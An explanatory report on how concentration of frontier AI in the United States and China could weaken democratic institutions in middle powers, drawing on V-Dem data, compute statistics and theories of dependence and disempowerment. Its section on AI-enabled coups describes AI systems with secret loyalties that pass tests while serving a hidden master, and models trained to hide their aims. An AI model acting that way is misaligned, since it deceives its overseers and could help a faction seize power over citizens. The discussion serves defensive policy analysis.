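# Whether middle powers can keep democratic institutions when advanced AI is concentrated in a few states

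## Middle powers, democratic institutions and the concentration of AI

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They also hold most of the chips and data centres that train and run those models. Democracies other than the United States use the technology, provide land and electricity for it or make parts of it, but hardly any could build their own replacement.

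The concentration of AI raises two worries about middle powers' democratic institutions, meaning competitive elections, an effective legislature, independent courts, free media and civilian control of the armed forces and police. A foreign government or company could use its control of the technology to sway what a country's voters and parliament decide. Or the country's own leaders could use AI to rule with less need for anyone's consent. The second would be a form of democratic backsliding, political scientists' term for people in office weakening those institutions, usually gradually and through measures that appear legal.

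### Which states are middle powers

A middle power is a state with real economic, military or diplomatic weight that is not a superpower. Scholars of international relations agree on little beyond that. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual criteria as material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and diplomatic self-description. A state may meet only some of these criteria.

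Chatham House, a London think tank, defines middle powers in AI as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern the technology. Schwab and colleagues wanted a definition that outsiders could check. They count a country as an AI middle power if none of its companies has trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the frontier threshold in a 2025 Californian law, and if its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models. France and Canada are harder to classify because Mistral AI and Cohere train and release general-purpose models, though estimates put both companies' training compute below the threshold. If a French company trained one model above it, France would leave the category with little change in its reliance on American chips. A looser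 definition, any influential state other than the United States and China, works better for a question about parliaments and courts.

A middle power need not be a democracy. When Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers in January 2026 to act together against coercion by the great powers, he hoped they would sustain a rules-based order. In *The Rise of Authoritarian Middle Powers*, Desrosiers and Cheeseman (2026) reply that this hope rests on an old view of middle powers based on Australia, Canada and Norway. They argue that many of today's middle powers, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, are authoritarian and do more to erode that order than to sustain it. The same confusion appears in AI policy. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes a club of "like-minded" AI middle powers that includes India, which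 Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) class as an electoral autocracy in *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey.

### Hosts, dependent states and suppliers

A middle power's place in the AI supply chain partly determines what a foreign power can do to it and how it can respond.

A *host state*, such as Malaysia, has large AI data centres on its territory, often foreign-owned. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for any advanced AI chip shipped to Malaysia and four other countries, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly, so an American company can bring chips into Malaysia on easier terms than a Malaysian company can.

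A *dependent state* gets frontier AI from foreign suppliers under foreign law. Canada is a dependent state even though it has its own developer, Cohere, because Cohere's models are below the frontier.

Other states control a *chokepoint*, an input that others need and cannot soon replace. Taiwan has the clearest one, because a single company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). South Korea arguably has one too, because Samsung and SK hynix make the high-bandwidth memory that goes into those chips (Kim, *Taiwan’s share of Korean chip exports more than doubles*).

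Many states hold several positions at once. Britain is a host, since its AI plan has drawn commitments of more than £14 billion in inward investment, according to Chatham House. It also depends on American models, and ECFR claims that the United States has already used its technological lead to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

A position in the AI supply chain does not by itself give a government control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the activities of companies headquartered in a country from those that take place on its territory. Swiss companies occupy nine recorded positions, while Swiss territory has only one. Vietnamese companies occupy one, while Vietnamese territory has four. To use these positions as leverage, the Swiss government would have to reach factories and offices abroad, and the Vietnamese government would have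 to give orders to foreign owners.

### Sovereignty and democracy

Sovereignty here means a government's freedom to set policy without another state's permission, while democracy concerns who controls that government. A country can gain sovereignty over AI without becoming more democratic, and governments discussing AI policy talk mostly about sovereignty. Chatham House defines "sovereign AI" as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests, but the definition doesn't specify who decides what those interests are. Saudi Arabia, for example, has a state-owned AI company and hopes to be an AI superpower by 2030. V-Dem classifies it as a closed autocracy, so success would give more power to a government that voters cannot remove.

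All four combinations exist:

- France has wide freedom of action, including its own nuclear weapons, and is a liberal democracy, though close enough to V-Dem's line that it might belong one category lower.
- Taiwan has little diplomatic freedom, since few governments recognise it and Chinese pressure keeps it out of most international bodies. It is a liberal democracy all the same.
- Turkey bought Russian air-defence missiles over American objections while it remained in NATO. Over the same years it became less democratic, and Nord and colleagues now treat its slide as complete because a stable autocracy has come out of it.
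- Belarus, a smaller state than the others, relies on Russia for money, energy and military backing, and is a closed autocracy.

A country's freedom to set its own policy can also change without a matching change in how democratic it is. A parliament that drops a tax on digital services under American pressure has lost some of that freedom, but the opposition can still campaign against the concession and win. A government that builds its own data centres has more freedom to set policy, but it may use the data centres to monitor the opposition.

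The separation has a limit, because V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy requires elected officials to hold political power in fact as well as on paper. If a foreign supplier could veto enough of a parliament's decisions, clean elections would choose people who decide very little, and the loss of sovereignty would become a loss of democracy. There is no agreed threshold for "enough", which is one reason people can disagree about whether the same trade concession harmed democracy.

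### How political scientists measure democratic institutions

V-Dem (short for Varieties of Democracy) draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, who score hundreds of features of government in 202 countries and territories. Two of its indices matter most for middle powers, and both run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers the quality of elections, individual rights, and freedom of expression, the media and association. The Liberal Democracy Index combines that with checks on the government: the rule of law, civil liberties, and judicial and legislative constraints on the executive. V-Dem also publishes the judicial and legislative constraints as separate measures, which is useful because one institution can weaken while others do not. Nord and colleagues find that legislative constraints in the United States fell by a third in 2025, while the electoral components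 held steady.

The count for the end of 2025 is 87 democracies, 31 liberal and 56 electoral, and 92 autocracies. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. In the same data, 44 countries are classed as moving towards autocracy and 18 as moving towards democracy. Italy and the United Kingdom are among the ten countries newly added to the 44, which also include the United States, the main supplier of frontier AI.

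The 44 countries include autocracies that have grown harsher as well as failing democracies. A country is counted when yearly falls of more than 0.01 on the electoral index add up to more than 0.1, so a government that captured the courts but left elections, parties and the press alone could stay off the list while its liberal score dropped. The rule is also slow by design. V-Dem sometimes adds a country years after its decline began and backdates the start, so the count may not yet show any effect of very recent AI systems.

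Electoral turnover, meaning that the party in office lost an election and left, is a cruder test. It doesn't depend on expert opinion, and a handover of power is hard to fake. But it doesn't measure what happens between elections, and popular governments can win honestly for decades. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, for example, held office continuously from 1955 to 1993. The measures work best together, with turnover as a check on the experts' judgments and the judicial and legislative scores as an earlier warning.

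### How concentrated AI is

Most estimates of national shares of compute trace back to one research organisation, Epoch AI, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest figure, based on customs and production records. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a research note by the bank MUFG that uses Epoch AI's data, is one of the few to show the share left for countries outside the leading few.

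| What the figure counts | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips supplied from 2022 to mid-2026, by the country where they ended up | United States 72%, China about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of GPU clusters in May 2025, by location | United States about 75%, China 15% | Epoch AI |
| All AI compute at the end of 2025, by owner | Five American companies 71% | Epoch AI |
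| Frontier compute, estimates for 2025–26 | United States 75%, China 15%, European Union under 5%, others 5% | MUFG |
| Cutting-edge models released in 2024 | United States and China 73, all other countries 13 | ECFR |

The American share of new supply is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that breaks down Epoch AI's customs data by year, puts it at 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Over the whole period, China received 18 percent of the chips but under 10 percent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker.

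The figures for China are the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the cluster data for China as a lower bound. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, perhaps a third of China's total. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, and ChinaTalk estimates that foreign data centres provide about a fifth of China's supply. A rack of chips in Malaysia can therefore have an American owner and a Chinese user, while officials in Washington decide whether to allow the next shipment. For a host state, the share of compute on its territory is probably the least informative of these measures.

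Counting models overstates the role of smaller countries, because a modest model counts as much as the largest. Poleg calculates, using data to August 2026, that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that others can run them on their own machines, can make middle powers somewhat less dependent on the states where AI is concentrated. It is therefore important to these powers how far such models trail the frontier. The best available proxy is the lag of Chinese models, because most of the leading Chinese companies publish their best models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. The true open-weight lag may differ somewhat, since not every Chinese company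 publishes its best work and companies elsewhere publish models too. The gap looks trivial when measured in points instead of months. *Taiwan critical to AI hardware resilience* (Yeh, 2026) reports from Stanford's index that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. A lag of several months can produce such a small difference when scores bunch together near the top of a test.

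Whether a six-month lag matters depends on the work. It would hardly affect a ministry that translates documents, but it might matter a great deal to one that defends a power grid against attackers using the newest model. In such uses, the *frontier premium*, the gap in capability between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives, would give a supplier real leverage. A government that downloads an open-weight Chinese model also still needs chips to run it.

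Any of these shares is hard to hold because total computing capacity from AI chips is growing so fast. It has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country with 5 percent of the total would have to expand its stock about 36-fold in three years to keep that share. Sales growth has slowed a little. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew faster, by 4.6 times in the latest year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe will own around 5 percent of the world's compute in 2031, roughly its current share.

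### Two questions for the evidence

Concentration on this scale shows that foreign states and firms have the means to pressure a democracy, but not that they can use them to override its decisions or change how it governs itself. Weak countries often give way to strong ones in ordinary bargaining, so a concession alone is little evidence of this. Better evidence would be a case in which voters, a parliament or a court had already made a decision, a foreign state or firm threatened to withhold something the country could not replace, and the decision was then reversed for reasons that the threat explains better than domestic politics does. Interference with the election itself would be even stronger evidence.

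Advanced AI might let domestic leaders rule without citizens' cooperation. At present, a president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders, and people to keep working and paying taxes, and any of them can refuse. AI would have to do enough of that work that their refusal would not threaten the president's hold on power, which is much harder than improving surveillance or making propaganda cheaper. If the AI systems came from abroad, the president would still need the cooperation of the supplier, a foreign company or government that could sell or withdraw it on its own terms.

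## Theories of how AI could weaken democracy from within

Governments have usually had to bargain with the people who paid their taxes, staffed their offices and fought their wars. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly to argue that this need pushed states towards public schools and wider political rights. States had to educate people to get productive workers, and offer recruits something in return to get a motivated army. Taxes are cheap to collect only if most people pay willingly, and even dictators need the cooperation of at least the people who guard them.

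Citizens of a democracy can influence their government by voting and by withholding their work, taxes or obedience. Several writers on AI argue that if governments no longer needed anything from citizens besides their votes, voting would give citizens little influence, or would not do so for long. People who think law and habit alone can sustain elections have less reason to accept these theories.

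### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare advanced AI to oil. A *rentier state* is one whose revenue comes largely from a source other than taxing its population's work. Many rentier states do little for their citizens, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to spread it, in four steps:

1. States and companies invest in people for two reasons. People bring in revenue, and people can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting.
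2. If AI and robots do most work more cheaply than people, income shifts to the owners of AI systems and of the chips, energy and land behind them.
3. Governments then live on taxes from those owners. They gain little from schools, roads or courts that make ordinary people more productive.
4. People without earnings have less to bargain with, so they struggle to defend the spending and the rights they still have.

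Drago and Laine suggest watching where state revenue comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of state revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect AI to do more damage than oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run the army and the ministries.

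Drago and Laine dispute the common argument that some jobs will stay human because customers want them to. Most parents, for instance, would prefer a human teacher, but in Drago and Laine's view that preference won't help if parents have no income and the state has no reason to fund schools.

The argument is weaker on voting, because automation directly removes only one of the two reasons in the first step. Pensioners pay little tax on work, yet governments court them because they vote, and a government facing an election would have the same reason to court the unemployed. Drago and Laine borrow a response from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues, which holds that states can't choose their institutions freely because they have to keep up with rivals. For example, scarce bronze weapons favoured small warrior elites, and power spread more widely when iron later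 armed whole armies of infantry. In the same way, a state that taxed AI to support its citizens might fall behind one that reinvested the money in AI. That pressure is probably strongest on countries that fear invasion and weaker on those that can rely on an ally.

The comparison with oil also fits middle powers poorly, because Norway owns its oil, but a dependent state would not own the AI it used. It would lose income tax as jobs disappeared, while much of the profit from AI went to companies in the United States or China. Its government would be short of money rather than free of the need to tax. It might rely more on the people who still had earnings, and so have to listen to them more. Or it might come to depend on payments from foreign companies or governments, which would make it a rentier state whose income was controlled from abroad. A state that hosts data centres is closer to the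 oil case if it can tax them without driving their owners away.

Drago and Laine accept that oil wealth does not always harm a country's politics. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and a study they cite found that other countries with fairly high levels of democracy also avoided the harm. They doubt that many countries can copy Norway, but the evidence they cite suggests that the danger is greatest where institutions are already weak.

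It is also unclear how soon any of this would happen. Drago and Laine expect a shortage of capable robots to delay the change, and they are unsure how fast AI will improve at tasks with little data or slow feedback. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over the last task. If that is right, a decade of rising wages would be weak evidence about what comes next, and the theory would be hard to test before it is too late to act on the result.

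### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine describe powerful people and organisations following their interests. Kulveit and colleagues think citizens could lose control even if nobody wanted to take it from them. In their account, people keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with human wishes partly through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and partly because these systems need people to run. As AI replaces people, the influence they have from being needed fades, and their deliberate acts become less effective.

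The argument about the state covers taxes, the security forces and the law. In this account, a ministry adopts AI because it is cheaper and faster, because other countries are doing it, and because software doesn't take bribes or build up a rival following. Each decision may be sensible. Eventually ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means, and oversight boards need more AI to check the answers. Police who can predict unrest can stop a protest before it puts pressure on anyone.

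Services might improve and crime might fall in the meantime. Elections would continue, so a measure of whether votes are free and fair would show nothing wrong. V-Dem's experts would have to judge whether elected officials still held power in practice, which is much harder to observe than ballot stuffing.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and sharing them out, would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse. Citizens who once funded the government would now live on its payments, which it could threaten to stop. This is a good objection to payments that ministers control. It applies less to payments that a constitution guarantees or an independent fund makes, though those depend on the courts to protect them.

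In a dependent state, most of the AI systems advising ministers would be foreign. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence to machines, but in such a state some of that influence would go to the foreign companies that train the machines and set their instructions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that this account gives the public almost no role. He argues that its feedback always makes matters worse, whereas new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

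But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and automation would change that. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting direct impact. Resistance has its best chance while companies and governments still depend on people, and it would have to win rules that outlast that dependence.

Jedlička's point about differences between countries is stronger. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global and permanent, but he expects countries to diverge because their labour laws, welfare systems and regulators differ. He thinks the European Union, for example, may absorb job losses better than the United States. If he is right, a middle power's own institutions could affect the outcome a good deal, even though it has little influence over how fast the technology develops.

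### AI-enabled coups

An *AI-enabled coup* is a seizure of power in which AI does work that once needed the cooperation of many people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one could happen. It was published by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI.

The report argues that established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Soldiers can also refuse orders, as some in South Korea in effect did in 2024 by acting slowly on martial law orders, but machines might not refuse. The whole army would not have to consist of machines, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

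The report identifies three risk factors:

- **AI loyal to institutional leaders.** Presidents and generals have real legal authority, which they can use to demand systems that put their orders first. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under threat from a rival rushes to buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Careful designers would face the same problem in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a parliament both claim to have the law on their side.
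- **Secret loyalties.** A developer could build a system that passes every test while serving a hidden master. If AI systems then design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached the army. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, although Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best systems for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy to themselves. If their rivals had equally good systems, each side could hold the other back.

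All three depend on AI far more capable than the systems available when the report came out in April 2025. The two kinds of loyalty matter most once armies and governments use AI widely.

A *self-coup*, in which a leader already in office tries to seize powers that the constitution denies them, doesn't require military robots. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use in full, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them selectively, for instance by investigating every donor to the opposition. Forethought adds that job losses could cause turmoil, which earlier research links to both coups and backsliding. The resistance that Jedlička hopes for could therefore give a leader an excuse for emergency powers.

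### Which risks apply to a state that rents its AI

Forethought wrote mainly about countries that build frontier AI. A president who rents frontier AI from abroad has less control over it, which sometimes protects democracy.

To make a rented system personally loyal, the president would need a supplier that agreed or didn't notice. Forethought points out that governments can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on their own, so a ban on partisan use could stay in place even if the president turned against it. But the supplier might care more about keeping the contract than enforcing the ban. The president could also download an open-weight model, retrain it and run it on local chips, and no supplier could intervene. An older model would probably be enough to track opposition activists.

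A leader who policed the country with rented AI would depend on the supplier in a crisis. The power to refuse orders would pass from thousands of soldiers and officials to a foreign company, or to the government that regulates it. The company might use that power to defend the constitution or to win a better contract.

Secret loyalties in AI models are a greater danger for a country that rents its AI. Forethought thinks company executives are the most likely to plant them, but it also names foreign adversaries. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty needs access to the model's inner workings, training data and code, and ideally AI about as good as the developer's. Few middle powers would have all of these. Open weights would let a government examine the model itself, but not its training data.

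Buying from several suppliers would limit the damage from any one of them. But Forethought warns that seemingly independent suppliers may all have used the same company's AI to design their products. Two American suppliers also answer to the same government, so having both would protect a middle power less against pressure from Washington than against one rogue executive.

Exclusive access is the least likely of the three for a middle power's leader, because a foreign company that sells to the president will normally also sell to opposition parties, newspapers and businesses. The exception is capabilities that suppliers think are too dangerous for general sale, where the supplier or its home government decides who in the country gets access. If the interior ministry receives an advanced hacking tool and parliament's security auditors do not, the supplier has strengthened the executive against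 parliament, perhaps without meaning to.

AI could also strengthen the people who check a government. Forethought recommends giving legislators from every major party and independent auditors access to powerful AI systems. An audit office could then read every public contract instead of a sample, and an overworked court could compare thousands of detention orders. Abuses would be easier to find, but a president could still ignore the court's ruling, so AI helps courts and auditors most where officials and police still follow their decisions.

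### When elites concede democracy

AI could endanger democracy if it made it easy enough to ignore citizens. A theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson helps to explain how much easier it would have to become, although they were writing about the origins of democracy and not about AI.

In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) describe a country run by a rich elite. The poor can threaten revolution, especially in a recession, when they have less to lose. The elite could promise them money, but it could break that promise once the economy recovers and the threat fades. Giving the poor the vote is harder to undo. In *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson add that small concessions may look like weakness and invite bigger demands, so the elite may have to choose between full democracy and force.

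In the simplest form of this condition, the elite concedes democracy when repression would cost it more than redistribution. Let *r* be the share of its income that the elite loses to redistribution under democracy, and *c* the share it loses by repressing. It keeps 1 − *r* if it concedes and 1 − *c* if it represses, so it concedes when *c* is greater than *r*. This assumes a revolution would be worse for the elite than either choice.

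Suppose, using invented figures, that redistribution would cost the elite 20 percent of its income and repression would cost 30 percent, counting soldiers' pay, output lost to strikes and the chance that the soldiers change sides. The elite concedes, because it keeps 80 percent instead of 70. If automation cuts the cost of repression to 10 percent, the elite can keep 90 percent by repressing, so it no longer concedes. The decision changes when the cost of repression falls below 20 percent.

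The threat of revolt may explain some differences between oil states. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that the threat led Oman's rulers to spend on public services, while Equatorial Guinea, with similar resource income per person, neglected its population. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and armed drones to make such threats less credible.

Citizens of middle-power democracies can already vote, so the question is whether an elite would try to take that right away. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that democracy gives the rich a motive for a coup because it redistributes more than dictatorship does. AI could strengthen that motive even if the cost of repression stayed the same. For example, if millions lost their jobs and voters taxed the owners of AI to support them, redistribution might cost the elite 40 percent of its income. Repression would then become attractive if it still cost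 only 30 percent. In this model, generous support for people who lose their jobs makes democracy less secure unless something also raises the cost of a coup, even though such support may be the best protection against poverty.

Redistribution can also become less costly for the elite. *Political Transition in a Small Open Economy*, a paper on the end of apartheid in South Africa, argues that elites fear democracy less when they can credibly threaten to move their money abroad, because voters then have a reason to keep taxes down. If redistribution cost the elite only 8 percent, it would accept democracy even if repression cost 10 percent. But the paper finds that this bargain requires fairly low inequality, because otherwise the poor have little reason to accept less redistribution. Automation could easily raise inequality and so make the bargain harder to reach.

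#### How courts, federalism and divided command change the result

In practice, the people and institutions that carry out the elite's orders can refuse, so repression does not have the fixed price assumed so far. Suppose successful repression costs 10 percent of the elite's income and a failed attempt costs 60 percent, because the leaders lose property or go into exile. Suppose too that each armed service has a 90 percent chance of obeying, whatever the others do.

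With a single service, the expected cost is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 percent. That is below the 20 percent cost of redistribution, so the elite represses. If three services with separate commanders all have to obey, the chance of success drops to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. The expected cost rises to about 24 percent, so the elite concedes.

A court can have a similar effect without troops. If its ruling that the orders are illegal lowers a single service's chance of obeying to 75 percent, the expected loss is 22.5 percent, which is again enough to make the elite concede.

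| Invented case | Cost of redistribution | Expected cost of repression | Elite's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20% | 30% | Concede |
| Automated repression, certain to succeed | 20% | 10% | Repress |
| Heavy redistribution after job losses | 40% | 30% | Repress |
| Automated repression, but money can leave easily | 8% | 10% | Concede |
| Automated repression, one service that may refuse | 20% | 15% | Repress |
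| The same, with three separate services | 20% | about 24% | Concede |
| The same, with one service and a court ruling | 20% | 22.5% | Concede |

Federalism increases the number of people who can refuse to cooperate with a president. A regional government with its own police and revenue does not have to help a president arrest opponents, and the opposition can govern a region while it is out of power nationally. Federalism offers less protection against the army, which federations normally keep under national command. Regional leaders can also use their independence to govern their own regions badly.

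Having three services protects democracy in this example only because each decides separately. If all three ran the same AI model with the same instructions, they would probably obey or refuse together, and the expected cost would fall back to about 15 percent. A country could lose most of this protection even if each service kept its own commander, budget and uniform. The court's ruling would also matter less if the machines ignored it.

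To guard against this, Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several independent developers, require several officials to approve large operations and perhaps let a court veto unlawful orders. A middle power that buys its weapons abroad would have to write such conditions into the contract and find a way to check that the supplier had met them.

The model also leaves out much of what restrains leaders in established democracies. It treats the elite as one group, although exporters, generals, judges and media owners often want different things. A party leader who expects to lose office some day has a reason to keep rules that allow a return to power. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd because they think it wrong, whatever they are paid. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions are very slow to change, but they argue that material incentives outweigh them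 in the long run. Their main examples are the changes that farming and industry brought to whole societies, which are weak evidence about whether one democracy will survive the next twenty years.

That inertia is a good reason to doubt that easier repression would quickly end democracy in a country like Norway. But much of it consists of the training and beliefs of officers, civil servants and police. A government that replaced these people with machines would lose those restraints unless someone built equivalent ones into the machines.

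## Theories of how AI dependence gives foreign states power

A government that replaces its officials and soldiers with AI rented from a foreign supplier comes to depend on that supplier as it once depended on those people. The supplier's home government may then be able to ask for favours. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1940s about when dependence on foreign trade gives one state this kind of power over another.

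### Asymmetric dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of how trade dependence gives one state power over another. Both countries in a trading relationship gain from it, but one usually gains more, or would find the other harder to replace. That country would lose more if trade stopped, so the other can ask for political favours in return for continuing to trade. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. By the late 1930s more than half of Bulgaria's exports went to Germany, while Bulgaria supplied only one or two percent of Germany's imports. Hirschman thought this kind of power could develop unplanned from trade that both sides had begun for commercial reasons.

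Trade can also make a country harder to coerce, which Hirschman called the supply effect. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen, in a column on interest.co.nz, lists modern versions such as stockpiling rare earths and becoming more self-sufficient in semiconductors. A government could also stockpile AI chips, but not access to a model that runs on a foreign company's servers. The nearest equivalent is to keep a copy of an open-weight model.

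#### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a middle power with a $1 trillion economy gets its AI from a country with a $30 trillion economy. A complete break would cost the middle power $50 billion a year, or 5 percent of its income, and the larger country $30 billion, or 0.1 percent. The dollar losses are fairly close, but the middle power's loss is 50 times as large as a share of income.

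Now suppose AI makes the larger economy grow tenfold, to $300 trillion, while its loss from a break in trade stays at $30 billion. That loss is now 0.01 percent of its income, and the share of income the middle power would lose is 500 times as large. The middle power has lost bargaining power without becoming poorer. This result assumes that the larger country's loss stays fixed. If its trade with the middle power also grew tenfold, a break would still cost it 0.1 percent of its income.

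Growth may not make the threat more believable. Exporters who stand to lose $30 billion will complain however rich the rest of their country has become, and a government that listens to them will demand something worth at least $30 billion before it risks a break. By contrast, a government that looks only at national income would consider the threat a tenth as costly to carry out.

A middle power can improve its position with the larger country that supplies its AI by finding another supplier or by controlling a chokepoint. Suppose a second supplier could replace most of what the middle power would lose in a break with the larger country, so that the break would cost the middle power only $10 billion. Or suppose the middle power made a component that the larger country's AI industry could not do without, so that a break would cost the larger country $600 billion.

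| Invented case | Middle power's loss | Larger country's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 billion (5%) | $30 billion (0.1%) |
| Larger economy grows tenfold | $50 billion (5%) | $30 billion (0.01%) |
| Middle power has a second supplier | $10 billion (1%) | $30 billion (0.1%) |
| Middle power controls a chokepoint | $50 billion (5%) | $600 billion (2%) |
| Larger country has replaced the chokepoint | $50 billion (5%) | $30 billion (0.1%) |

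A middle power with a second supplier can refuse any demand that would cost it more than $10 billion. A chokepoint leaves it as exposed as before, but the larger country would also suffer if it carried out its threat, so it would probably not risk a break over something like a digital services tax. It might risk one over something it considered vital, since the middle power would still suffer more. The chokepoint also lasts only until the larger country learns to make the component itself.

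#### Why the weaker side may not give way

*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (Wagner, 1988) uses bargaining theory to show that even very unequal dependence need not bring political influence. A country in a strong bargaining position can use it to get a better price, but once it has done so, it must offer something in return for any political concession. For example, if a larger country already charged so much for AI that a middle power gained nothing from buying it, threatening to stop selling would give the larger country no leverage. If it charged less, the middle power would lose something when sales stopped, and so would be easier to coerce.

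Wagner's model assumes two governments that know everything relevant about each other. In AI, a company usually sets the price, and its government decides whether the company may sell abroad. If competition keeps the price low, foreign customers gain a lot from the service, and the government can threaten to take that gain away even though it never bargained over the price. So Wagner's limit is probably weaker for AI than for trade that governments manage themselves.

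Hirschman came to doubt his early account for a different reason. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), he argued that a dependent country tends to concentrate on escaping its dependence, while the dominant country is preoccupied with other things. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sees the reverse in AI. He argues in *The Awareness Gap* that the great powers understand better than most middle powers what access to AI is worth. His main example is a set of Biden administration rules that sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced chips. The rules put members of the European Union in different tiers, which endangered joint projects, yet the governments concerned showed little public reaction.

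Leicht adds that this ignorance can also frustrate the stronger side, because a government that doesn't know what it would lose won't offer much to keep it. But such a government also won't look for a second supplier in time.

### Weaponized interdependence

Hirschman's theory is about pairs of countries, but the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). International payments and internet traffic run through a few hubs, partly because people want to join the network that everyone else uses. A government with authority over a hub can spy on its users (the "panopticon effect") or shut them out (the "chokepoint effect").

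One of the main cases is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging service banks use for international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. To have this power, a state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can make the company comply.

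Frontier AI has much of this structure, since a few companies serve customers all over the world and most of them answer to one government. The panopticon effect might be even stronger than in banking. Payment records show who paid whom, but a ministry that asked a foreign model for help with a negotiation could reveal how much it was willing to concede. Running the model on local servers would reduce that risk if the supplier had no access to them. On shutting users out, Leicht argues that if much of the world came to run on American models, the United States could gain enormous control by attaching conditions to continued access.

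A ministry can change its AI model without waiting for anyone else, provided it can find one that is good enough and can afford to move its systems over. Payment networks are different, because a bank needs one that other banks use and so gains little by leaving SWIFT on its own. The power to cut a country off from AI therefore depends heavily on how good the alternative models are.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

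*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, sorts possible futures by the quality of the alternatives, expressed as the frontier premium, and by how fast the frontier advances. These two variables give four worlds, called Adopt for Advantage, Chokepoint World, Tiered Access and Transform or Die.

Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, because the gains come from huge amounts of compute and because developers can stop *distillation*, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies push to restrict the most powerful models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see an early sign of this in June 2026, when the US government temporarily cut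 off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. A middle power's best protection in this world may be a place in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to exclude it.

The worked example suggests how leverage would differ in the other three combinations:

- **Slow progress, large premium.** Losing access would still hurt, since no alternative came close. But the loss would grow slowly, and a middle power would have time to negotiate, find partners or build something of its own. The larger country would also have time to replace any chokepoint that others held.
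- **Fast progress, small premium.** Suppliers of models would have little leverage because open models would be nearly as good. Suppliers of chips would have more, since everyone would need to run the latest models at scale. A country that was slow to adopt AI could still fall behind without anyone threatening it.
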